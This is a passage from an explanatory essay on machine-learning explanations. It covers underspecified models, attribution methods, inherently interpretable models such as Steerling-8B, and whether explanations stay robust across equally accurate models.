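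D'Amour and colleagues nevertheless name explanations, along with causal diagrams, as promising ways to express what an application requires. Because requirements differ between applications, a common format would save developers from inventing a new training method each time. Ross and colleagues add that a rule such as "the output must not change when the mark changes" requires someone to produce realistic altered images, while a gradient penalty requires only a mask. For a cue as simple as the scanner mark, altering the images is easy and the direct rule seems better. The penalty is more attractive when nobody knows how to remove the cue cleanly.

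### What explanations are for

On the most modest view, an attribution is a check on a hypothesis that someone has already named. Before looking at any attribution maps, the developer writes down the suspected cue, the explanation method, its settings and the score that would count as reliance on the cue. Trying the method on models known to use or ignore the cue also helps. Fixing the method in advance matters because methods often contradict each other, so a developer who chose one after seeing the results could pick the most convenient answer. Rawal and colleagues warn that the wrong choice of method can misinform regulators. They cite a survey of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, in which one in three relied on anecdotal evaluation.

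If a developer can name the cue, altering it and watching the output is usually a better test than examining an explanation. But some cues are hard to alter, such as the signs of age in a patient's bones, and developers can use attributions to search thousands of images for the few worth editing by hand. Explanations can also still lead to the discoveries that made them attractive, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, provided that developers treat a surprising map as a reason to form a hypothesis and then test it on other images.

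Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. On this view, a large Rashomon set helps, because one of its accurate models may be simple enough to understand. Reading the model itself removes the risk of relying on a wrong explanation. Anyone who sees the weights $(0, 1)$ knows that the model depends on the scanner. But readable models can be underspecified too, as Laberge and colleagues' house-price models were, and reading one of them doesn't reveal what the others would do.

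*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that large language models are an exception to Rudin's advice. It presents Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo, who led the planted-cue study of hand X-rays, is a co-author. The paper argues that explanations of a finished model are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training makes them valid. For example, removing a word produces an input unlike anything the model has seen, so its response may not show what the word contributed.

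Steerling-8B learns to fill in randomly masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. Its output also passes through a layer of labelled concepts, and the score for a candidate word $y$ is an exact sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Madsen and colleagues require an attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the score will change when someone removes a word or edits a concept. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

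They also address the problem of conflicting explanations, because different training runs would share a list of concepts, a way of representing a missing word and a way of adding up contributions. Comparisons between runs would be much cleaner, since a difference couldn't come from the choice of baseline. The runs could still use different evidence, because two models can give the same concept different weights. A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

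Training with masks may reduce underspecification, but the resulting model isn't necessarily useful. If training hides each X-ray feature half the time by setting it to 0, the linear model must sometimes predict from one feature alone, and its only optimal weights are $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. Every seed then gives the same model, with a valid explanation, but that model relies on the scanner as much as on the lung.

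*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that the right standard for an explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. Someone debugging a particular model needs an explanation of that model, even if other good models work differently, but someone who wants to learn about the world needs an explanation that holds across good models. If race is unimportant in one accurate model of reoffending but important in another, the first model is no evidence that race is unimportant in general.

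The argument draws on the philosophy of science, where agreement between independent methods counts as evidence that a result is real. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. Hancox-Li leaves open how independent the models in a Rashomon set are. Models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, so multiplying their error rates would make a result seem far more certain than it is. If a hundred networks all rely on the scanner mark, that is good evidence of a real pattern in one hospital's images, but not of a pattern in the disease.

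Agreement among models can also depend on which features the data leave out. The 2026 paper by Donnelly and colleagues analyses credit data in which the share of a person's accounts with an unpaid balance looks important in every good model when it is the only feature. When the models can use other features, the range of its importance across good models includes zero. The paper's method widens this range to allow for unrecorded features, but the analyst has to supply a limit on how much those features could matter. The recorded data can't provide that limit, so it has to come from someone who knows why borrowers default.
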